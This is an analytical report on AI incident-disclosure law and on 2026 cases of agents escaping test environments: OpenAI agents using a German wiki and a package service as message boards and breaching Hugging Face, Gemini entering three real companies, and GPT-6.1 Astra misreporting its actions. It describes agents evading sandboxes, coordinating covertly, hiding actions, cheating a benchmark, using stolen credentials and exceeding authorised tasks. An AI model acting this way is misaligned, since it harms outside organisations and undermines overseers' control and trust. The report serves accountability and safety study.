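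A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but doesn't face this penalty if it fails to.

The public can't obtain the confidential filings through records requests. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from the state's public-records law, on the grounds that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual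 report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The report will probably show roughly how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which companies' models were involved.

The exemption from the public-records law has no end date. Secrecy makes sense while a weakness is unrepaired, but a report stays exempt long after the company has fixed it.

### The Midas Project's allegation

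Developers' duty to follow their own frameworks led to a dispute within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's original safety framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them and had therefore violated SB 53.

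OpenAI denied this, saying its framework required those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy in its tests. The company acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

An outsider can't settle the dispute by reading the framework, because the two sides interpret the same words differently. If OpenAI's reading is right, the question becomes whether the autonomy tests were good enough, and the evidence is in its evaluation records. SB 53's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith would also help a company that misread its own ambiguous text, but that protection doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

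Bonta did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the claims are public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and no court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law. The Midas Project's allegation therefore remains unproven.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53, changing the document against which the state would judge the company. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and covers, among other things, practices that go beyond what the law requires. Separating the two has a legitimate purpose, since a company may want to experiment with internal rules without making each one a legal duty. But a critic who finds that OpenAI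 departed from the Preparedness Framework must now also show that it broke a promise in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The newer document says that OpenAI tailors its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment "as appropriate", and it describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also keep technical documentation that includes test results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The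 Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to harm, including a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

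The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the law also binds companies that don't sign. A signatory to the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a safety framework and, by the time it places a model on the market, a report on the model's risks and evaluations. It must publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The report to the AI Office is AI's closest equivalent to the FDA's drug files, though no approval depends on it.

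The code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, once a signatory becomes aware of the event, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. These reports go to the authorities, and the code doesn't require the company to publish them.

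It is less clear whether the rules apply to an incident during a test. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that an agent that escaped its sandbox was still part of a laboratory test. A regulator could answer that the test stopped being one when the agent reached someone else's server. OpenAI's own document applies its risk process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

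### New York and the federal government

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents to the state. New York's deadline is 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred, while California's is 15 days after the incident is discovered. New York's deadline therefore comes sooner only if the developer decides quickly, and a developer in California has less to gain from a long internal debate. The New York act also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

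Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315, as has Congress in the FRONTIER Act, which is still pending. A federal law could change what California learns, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Even without preemption, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule with equivalent or stricter incident reporting, which a developer may then follow instead of the state's. Because the federal rule need not require reports to California, a developer that chose this option could lawfully stop sending incident reports to the office. The office's annual summary might then show fewer incidents than had occurred.

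### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

None of these laws was written mainly for the kind of behaviour that embarrassed OpenAI in 2026, which involved unauthorised actions by agents that often caused no measurable damage. When the press reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, the company said it had not disclosed this because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV. It promised criteria for unauthorised activity that fell short of a breach.

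On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework, which it calls voluntary, for "tracking, investigating, and disclosing instances of model misalignment". Gulf News reports that the company defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. That definition could include a huge number of minor errors, so the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing every odd output. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that the cases of interest include new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight.

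Any employee can flag a possible case and request publication. Safety and alignment staff then decide whether to disclose it, considering what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They assign the case to one of three tracks. The targets of six and 12 business days apply to cases that are ready for disclosure or need only a minor investigation. Cases that are complex or involve third parties go on the large-investigation track, which has no fixed timetable.

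According to ITPro, a published report will cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. The company can publish before it has solved the problem, though it may withhold details for security or legal reasons.

The framework's main weakness is that its large-investigation track has no fixed deadline, so the public can't tell when a report on a serious case is late. The short deadlines apply only to the cases that matter least. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* cites the company as saying that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the large-investigation track. A company needs time to secure systems and inform victims after an attack of that size, and a rushed report might be wrong. OpenAI could still promise a brief notice within a fixed period, even if the full account took months.

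Focusing on new behaviour can also leave repeated incidents unreported. OpenAI said it stayed silent about the wiki partly because it had reported something similar before. If a model's tenth unauthorised upload looks like its first, staff could reasonably decide that researchers would learn nothing from another report. But for someone judging risk, the most useful information may be that the uploads kept happening, which individual reports can't show.

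OpenAI's first six reports also show how long disclosure took under the old practice. OpenAI presented them as covering behaviour seen in the previous six months, but NDTV dates the earliest incident to October 2025, eleven months before publication. In that incident, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model that could not find the information it needed uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and then tried to cite it as a source.

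OpenAI argued that the industry had no explicit standard for disclosing misalignment and that it hoped to start one. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed such a standard, the EU code, which sets deadlines, but conceded that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. Both points seem right. OpenAI also plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Until then, the company that owns the model decides which findings count, and nobody outside the company can appeal. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told NPR that the process remained "internal and voluntary" but was a step in the right direction.

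California's lawsuit suggests how much a voluntary process may leave out. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped OpenAI's control in tests. The figure comes from the company's own reports to the attorney general's office. It is not a count of confirmed attacks, and OpenAI may have published some of the cases. In response to the lawsuit, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and cited the misalignment framework as one of its efforts to be transparent.

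### Four findings under these rules

The table applies the rules to four findings from a large developer that has signed the EU code. The last column assumes the developer has a framework like OpenAI's. Some entries are judgements about unclear wording that no court has interpreted.

| Finding | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and code) | Voluntary framework | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
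| **A dangerous capability in an unreleased model** | No incident report. A summary of any internal-use risk assessment goes to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. | No incident report. The results go to the AI Office in the model report by the time of release. | Probably not covered, because a capability isn't misalignment. | Only in summary, if the company releases the model. |
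| **An agent posts to public sites during a test, without clear harm** | Usually no. If it deceived the developer to subvert controls and showed materially increased catastrophic risk, a report is due in 15 days. | Probably no, because no category clearly fits. | Covered if staff judge that it merits disclosure. The target is 6 or 12 business days. | Only if the company publishes it or an outsider notices. |
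| **Unauthorised access to another organisation** | Depends on harm or deception. If it qualifies, a report is due in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. | Probably yes, within 5 days, to the AI Office and national authorities, if the breach is serious and the testing exclusion doesn't apply. | Covered, with no fixed deadline. | Not from the official filings. |
| **A chatbot fails child-safety tests** | No. | No incident report for a failed test. If a child suffers serious harm, a report is due in 15 days, or 10 days for a death. | Probably not, unless the behaviour is new and unauthorised. | No general duty to publish. |

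Timing matters most in the first case. Suppose staff find in January that an internal model can help a novice make a pathogen. The Office of Emergency Services might receive a summary in March, but the public would get one only if the company released the model, perhaps in September after adding safeguards. If the company shelved the model, it might never publish anything, even though its staff had used the model for months and a thief could have stolen it. Releasing a later model wouldn't necessarily make the finding public, since the transparency report covers the model being released.

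The laws cover harm that has happened or a heightened risk of disaster, and the agent that posts to public sites may involve neither. Its posts show that the sandbox failed, and the same failure could let an agent do something worse later, even if a developer can fairly call a few thousand junk posts a nuisance. A rule that required a confidential report whenever an agent left its test environment without permission would be easier to apply than one based on damage, because staff could usually check network logs to see whether the agent had left, but it would also produce many trivial reports.

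European and Californian rules differ most on unauthorised access. A serious breach is enough to trigger the European reporting deadline, while the Californian one requires a connection to catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might qualify in California because OpenAI's agent tried to hide its actions during the test, according to Varghese. Lawyers could dispute whether the agent was trying to deceive OpenAI or only Hugging Face, and whether a cybersecurity evaluation is one "designed to elicit this behavior". From 2027, New York may require a report within 72 hours for incidents its law covers.

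The clearest gap in these disclosure rules concerns chatbots that harm children. If a developer found that its model gave sexual or self-harm content to simulated 13-year-olds in a third of conversations, none of SB 53's duties would apply, because the risk falls outside the act's definition of catastrophe. In the EU, the developer might have to include the finding in its model report if it had identified a systemic risk to children, but the incident rules would apply only after a real child had suffered serious harm. Consumer-protection law might apply if the company had told parents the product was safe, but a state would have to learn that the tests existed and then sue.

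## How have unreported test incidents come to light?

Some test incidents became public in 2026 because AI agents had left traces on computers their developer didn't control. A website's edit history or a victim's security logs can reveal an incident even when the developer has published nothing. Others came to light when a developer searched its own logs again, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

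### Agents on a German wiki

DSEwiki is a German software developers' wiki that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the decade before AI agents made their first successful post there on 24 May 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents were working on timed tasks that required them to look things up on the web. They used the wiki to share answers, links and ways around the restrictions on what they could do online.

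A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them, apparently as ordinary spam. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and made backup copies when they noticed that pages were disappearing. Activity stopped on 22 June and resumed only briefly, on 1 and 2 July.

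The moderator had seen the incident within ten days but had no reason to connect it with a test at an AI company. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, made that connection in late August with fellow researchers Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. After the Hugging Face attack, they wondered whether other agents had left signs of unauthorised activity on the web. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list the kinds of site where agents with limited web access might still be able to write. The list included early wikis, and the team used a script to investigate each kind of site.

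The moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. They published their report on 4 September, 103 days after the first successful post.

### Tracing the posts to OpenAI

The agents had posted under more than 3,700 names, about half of which seemed to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Names alone are weak evidence, because anyone can type a company's name into a wiki. The network addresses narrowed the search a little, because about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other customers.

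The best evidence came from visits to the wiki that a prankster could not easily have faked. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began to appear in the wiki's records. They browsed as a person would and didn't post. The editing stopped the next day, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. The timing could be a coincidence, since a training run may have ended then, and the brief return of the editing in July suggests that any shutdown was incomplete.

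OpenAI settled the main question on 5 September, when it acknowledged that the agents were its own.

News reports gave three different totals for the posts. Reuters, which broke the story, reported more than 15,000 edits to DSEwiki, a German wiki. SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki and roughly 18,000 across all the sites the researchers had found by then, including PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. The Next Web attributed all 18,000 to DSEwiki, apparently by mistake. Reuters's "more than 15,000" is consistent with SiliconANGLE's 17,000, but it isn't clear why Reuters used the lower figure.

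The researchers could not tell how the agents had chosen this wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using it, so that later versions of the model already knew where to go, but he would like OpenAI to confirm this. The researchers also acknowledged gaps in their understanding of what the agents had done, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. They had only what the agents wrote on the site, and not the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), which OpenAI may have. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* quotes their view that the chain of thought would reveal much more about the agents' motives.

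### What OpenAI reportedly knew

Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity, but others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. According to Nolan, unnamed employees also said executives had pressured them to keep quiet.

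OpenAI denied part of this. "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false," a spokesperson told Reuters. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, the company also said it could not respond properly to the report because Reuters and the researchers had refused its request for access. It added that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

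Willison called the denial quite narrow. It concerns the lawyers and leaves open whether executives chose not to publish. He also couldn't see why OpenAI would try to cover up something when the evidence was on public websites. The objection is fair, but for about three months nobody publicly connected that evidence with OpenAI, and the researchers found it only through a deliberate search.

In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and written about it in publications such as system cards. It thought it had already described similar behaviour in its research on internal coding agents and its safety notes for GPT-5.6. The company didn't say when it had learned of the wiki, and according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, it did not immediately reply when asked what it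 had known and why it had waited.

The network records suggest that someone at OpenAI had seen the wiki by 21 June, nearly 11 weeks before publication. Reuters' sources said that officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which could mean a later date. Both accounts could be true if the people who looked at the site in June didn't tell senior colleagues until later in the summer. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without seeing internal messages.

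OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, had also reported the discovery of "rare cases" during training in which agents without communication tools found other ways to collaborate. The company illustrated these with an invented example that it called highly representative. It may have meant the wiki, but it named no website and gave no number of posts, so readers could not have learned that agents had filled a stranger's website with thousands of messages. Nolan also reports a complaint from Representative Pat Ryan, who said OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack.

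### Volunteers search for more sites

The four researchers published their data, which let others look for the same agents elsewhere. Within hours, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the posters' odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, an online group that said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

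Between May and July, AI agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes several other sites that agents used. Agents exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had also used other people's exposed access keys to retrieve crime figures from an FBI website. The figures were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into a private FBI database. DeGraff found further evidence in the publicly visible log of a Vanderbilt University statistics page, which had recorded tens of thousands of requests.

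These discoveries are less certain than the original one. Most were small, sometimes only a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed many of them. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but in most cases could not trace the agents to a company. When Axios published its article, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. It did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions about the other sites, though it had said it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

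The original researchers added 10 sites to their report, Nolan counted at least 12 more, and Swarmchasers claimed at least 14. Adding these totals would count some sites twice because the lists overlap. The chemistry wiki, for instance, is in both Nolan's article and the Swarmchasers' list.

Searching for known names and phrases is also biased towards agents that resemble the ones already found. It would probably miss an agent from another developer that wrote in a different style. Now that the names have been published, a hoaxer can copy them, so posts reliably dated before 4 September are better evidence than later ones.

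### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. By then, people at OpenAI had seen several warning signs, which OpenAI describes in the technical report it published in August.

The incident began on 12 May, when an agent left a note in a service that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test environments, asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and replied, and the service became an unintended message board. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the board, as well as cases of agents having internet access they weren't supposed to have.

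On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning of the internal network. The responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the service late on 4 July. The next day, staff opened a security case and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. Staff took it offline, preserved its storage and withdrew the agents' credentials. On 6 July they reported a flaw to the software's maker, and on 7 July they resumed the cyber tests. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and started a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

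After Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led staff to investigate a cyber evaluation. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

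Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own logs, without needing OpenAI's records. It recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other*. Its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have identified the source without help. DSEwiki's moderator was in a much weaker position. An AI company with security staff and customers to protect will investigate a breach, but a volunteer who looks after a dormant wiki is more likely to delete the spam without investigating.

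The account of May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and didn't cover the earlier incidents or the company's own investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped.

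### Why the warnings didn't reach decision-makers

OpenAI's staff had recorded evidence of the message board at least twice before the security case of 5 July. OpenAI says that when the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents handled that case, they did not know about the board, or did not know what the communication between agents meant. The company has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

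Part of the explanation is that different people held different pieces of evidence. One team saw the notes and internet access in May, another traced the network scan in June, and a third group responded to the service outage in July. The July responders could fix the outage by closing the known flaw and rebuilding the service, without asking why agents on separate tasks had been cooperating for weeks. The rebuild also cleared the message board, but staff had preserved the old storage and could examine it later.

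The June alert may have been easier to dismiss because it came from a cybersecurity evaluation, where an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working as planned. The responders needed to know whether the agents were attacking the assigned target or something else. A rule that automatically ignores alerts from such tests would also dismiss alerts about attacks on other targets.

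How a company labels an event also affects who hears about it. OpenAI treated misalignment mainly as a matter for researchers, while a breach of another company went to security staff, executives and outside lawyers. An agent that leaves an odd note on an internal server might seem interesting to a researcher and harmless to a security engineer. Both could make reasonable decisions within their own jobs and still might not tell the person who could stop the run or notify the public.

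OpenAI says it is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can halt a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These changes should help warnings reach someone who can act on them. The company decides separately whether to tell the public, under its voluntary disclosure framework.

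OpenAI also reports that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It reached this conclusion after using what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching the same behaviour. The result is therefore better evidence that OpenAI could catch a repeat of the July attack than that it could catch a new kind of incident.

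### Searching old logs

Once staff know what to look for, they can find events that nobody noticed at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed old records and found that agents had written a file to the package service as early as 20 April. It also found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research task had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. That was more than six weeks before the main attack, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

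The logs also helped explain why agents had persisted with the attack. The agents were taking a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. OpenAI needed the agents' reasoning to work out this motive, because Hugging Face's logs could show only what the agents did.

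OpenAI reported more than 80 cases of lost control to California's attorney general, including the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK, the state's complaint describes incidents involving software repositories, websites and government databases, and alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. When the state served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, a spokesperson said the company had notified affected organisations and was still reviewing its models' activity.

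Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed test incidents of their own in July and August. A similar incident occurred during cyber tests by UK AISI, a government tester. Agents in separate runs, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub into a message board. Steptoe notes that UK AISI described this in an incident report.

Such searches work only if the records survive. OpenAI was able to reconstruct the early message board partly because staff had saved the storage before rebuilding the service. If they had wiped it to restore the service faster, OpenAI would have had less evidence, even though nobody had meant to hide anything.

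### Findings that leave no outside trace

The German wiki was unusually easy for outsiders to investigate because the site kept deleted pages and network addresses, many of the agents named themselves after their developer, and people at OpenAI visited from the company's own network. If the agents had used ordinary usernames on a site that deletes its history, the researchers might have found nothing, or only strange messages they couldn't trace to anyone.

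Even a complete set of public posts doesn't show how often a model misbehaves. Seventeen thousand posts could come from a few agents that posted constantly or many that posted once or twice. The 3,700 names don't show how many agents posted, since one agent can use several names. Outsiders also can't count the agents that took the same test and never used the wiki.

When a test stays on the company's own servers, outsiders cannot find evidence of what happened. The public learned that Claude Opus 4 had threatened a fictional engineer in such a test only because Anthropic published the result.

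If OpenAI's new controls contain its agents better, outsiders will find fewer incidents on public websites, whether or not the models have become less inclined to break the rules. An agent that tries to reach the internet and fails may be as inclined to break them as one that succeeds, but the evidence of its attempt exists only in the developer's logs.

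## What have employees and journalists revealed?

When a test leaves no public trace, outsiders usually learn of it only if someone with inside knowledge tells them. In 2026 several employees did so, most of them through reporters. Some passed on documents, and some described what had happened in a test. Others warned about how their company worked or gave a general opinion that the technology was dangerous. These kinds of disclosure support different conclusions.

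An authentic document shows what someone at the company wrote and when, but not whether it was true or whether other documents contradict it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders who raise concerns, describes a 200-page Meta document that became public in August 2025 and permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual interactions with minors. The document was strong evidence of what Meta's rules allowed, but it didn't show how often chatbots had such conversations.

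A factual account of a test describes what a model did and under what conditions. The developer can confirm or deny it, and an investigator with access to the logs can check it against them. Its reliability depends heavily on whether the source watched the test, read the results or heard about them from a colleague.

Some warnings are about how a company tests or supervises its models, and may not include any risk findings. AIWI, which did not ask the companies for their side, lists an example from April 2025, when OpenAI insiders said the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. If they were right, the resulting system cards would be less trustworthy, even if no particular result is missing from them.

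An insider's general opinion, such as a belief that developers should stop training new models, deserves more attention if the insider has seen unpublished results. But outsiders can't assess those results unless the insider describes them.

### Emails about monitoring at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the report, which DT Next republished, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

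The employees had no permission to speak publicly, and the report does not give their names or jobs. The Times viewed messages in which employees raised the concern about monitoring and asked about vulnerabilities in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The claim that OpenAI added no security protocols in response is based on the employees' accounts. The evidence that they gave a warning is therefore stronger than the evidence that nobody acted on it.

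Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster". The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which could affect its coverage. But in his published reply, Pusateri didn't dispute the emails, and OpenAI could easily have said so if they were fake.

OpenAI's later disclosures partly support the employees. In the week before the article appeared, the company said a review of old records had found unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time. Poor monitoring was only part of the problem before the Hugging Face attack, because a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June and they let the test continue. The emails concern a practice rather than a result, so they don't show that executives knew agents were already getting out of their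 test environments.

The same article describes how internal records could have leaked without any employee deciding to share them. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. A Hacktron researcher said the flaw could have given him full access to OpenAI's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI's chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

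### Google's silence about Gemini

In May 2026, the security company Irregular tested the hacking skills of Google's Gemini with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve information from a target's software. The target was a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and the test environment accidentally had internet access.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* summarises The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the result. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it entered a real company's protected system. In two others, it searched the web for the name of the fictional company in the test, found login details for other companies in public repositories and used them to enter protected systems.

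Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Irregular had also run the tests behind the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer. Google said nothing publicly until the Journal contacted it in September, about seven weeks after learning of the break-ins. Asianet Newsable's summary doesn't identify the Journal's source, but this matters less because Google confirmed the story.

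Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had mistaken the three websites for part of the authorised test. Google had made sure that the three organisations knew before the public did, and it said it had also notified federal authorities.

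Google gave several reasons for not publishing. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google said that the break-ins had caused no harm and that Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. For the same reason, Google didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment. It also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which an organisation invites researchers to find and report flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because the three companies had not invited Gemini.

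Google's account may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check it. Google didn't name the three companies or the version of Gemini, saying only that it wasn't the newest. Google and Irregular also control the transcripts that would prove the model stopped. If the account is right, Google withheld a result that was partly to its credit. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude did not stop when it realised that it was accessing real companies. Safety researchers would have learned something from comparing how the two models behaved after the same tester made similar mistakes.

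Irregular said the problem was the same one that had affected other developers and that it had fixed all known issues weeks earlier. It had already published a report on the confusion over names and the accidental internet access. Once several of Irregular's clients had disclosed incidents, a reporter had good reason to ask its other clients whether they had any, though the Journal's inquiry may have started differently.

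Details can change as one outlet repeats another's story. The Hindustan Times headline *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* calls the victims AI companies, though Google has not said what business they are in.

### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

The Journal's other major disclosure that month concerned OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for release in October. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the release, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Journal on the record.

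*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it didn't accurately report the actions it had taken. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

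This is a factual account from someone whose job made them directly responsible for the results, and the company stands by it. But it leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to judge how bad the results were. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the report did not identify. The published accounts give no failure rates or numbers of runs, so Jain's description could mean that deception rose from 1% to 2% of tasks or from 20% to 40%.

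The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was hard to make an agent persist through obstacles without exceeding its permissions. The missing figures would let outsiders see how much of the overstepping came with that extra persistence and how much came from something else.

OpenAI plans to investigate the decline and keep refining the underlying model. California requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so if OpenAI never deploys GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain's interview could remain the fullest public account of these tests.

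### Warnings from current and former staff

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic in early October 2026. He would know better than most what the company leaves out of its system cards. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

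Robinson's essay is mainly a warning about practices. He criticised "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards as problems emerge. He argued that developers should learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build in several layers of protection because they expect equipment and people to fail. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

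Robinson used two OpenAI incidents as examples, both of which OpenAI had already reported. One was the Hugging Face attack. In the other, which came later, a model in training got around its internet restrictions, and monitoring alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically as it was supposed to. Robinson's criticism may persuade readers that these failures had a common cause, but his examples don't reveal a result that OpenAI had withheld, and his argument didn't need one.

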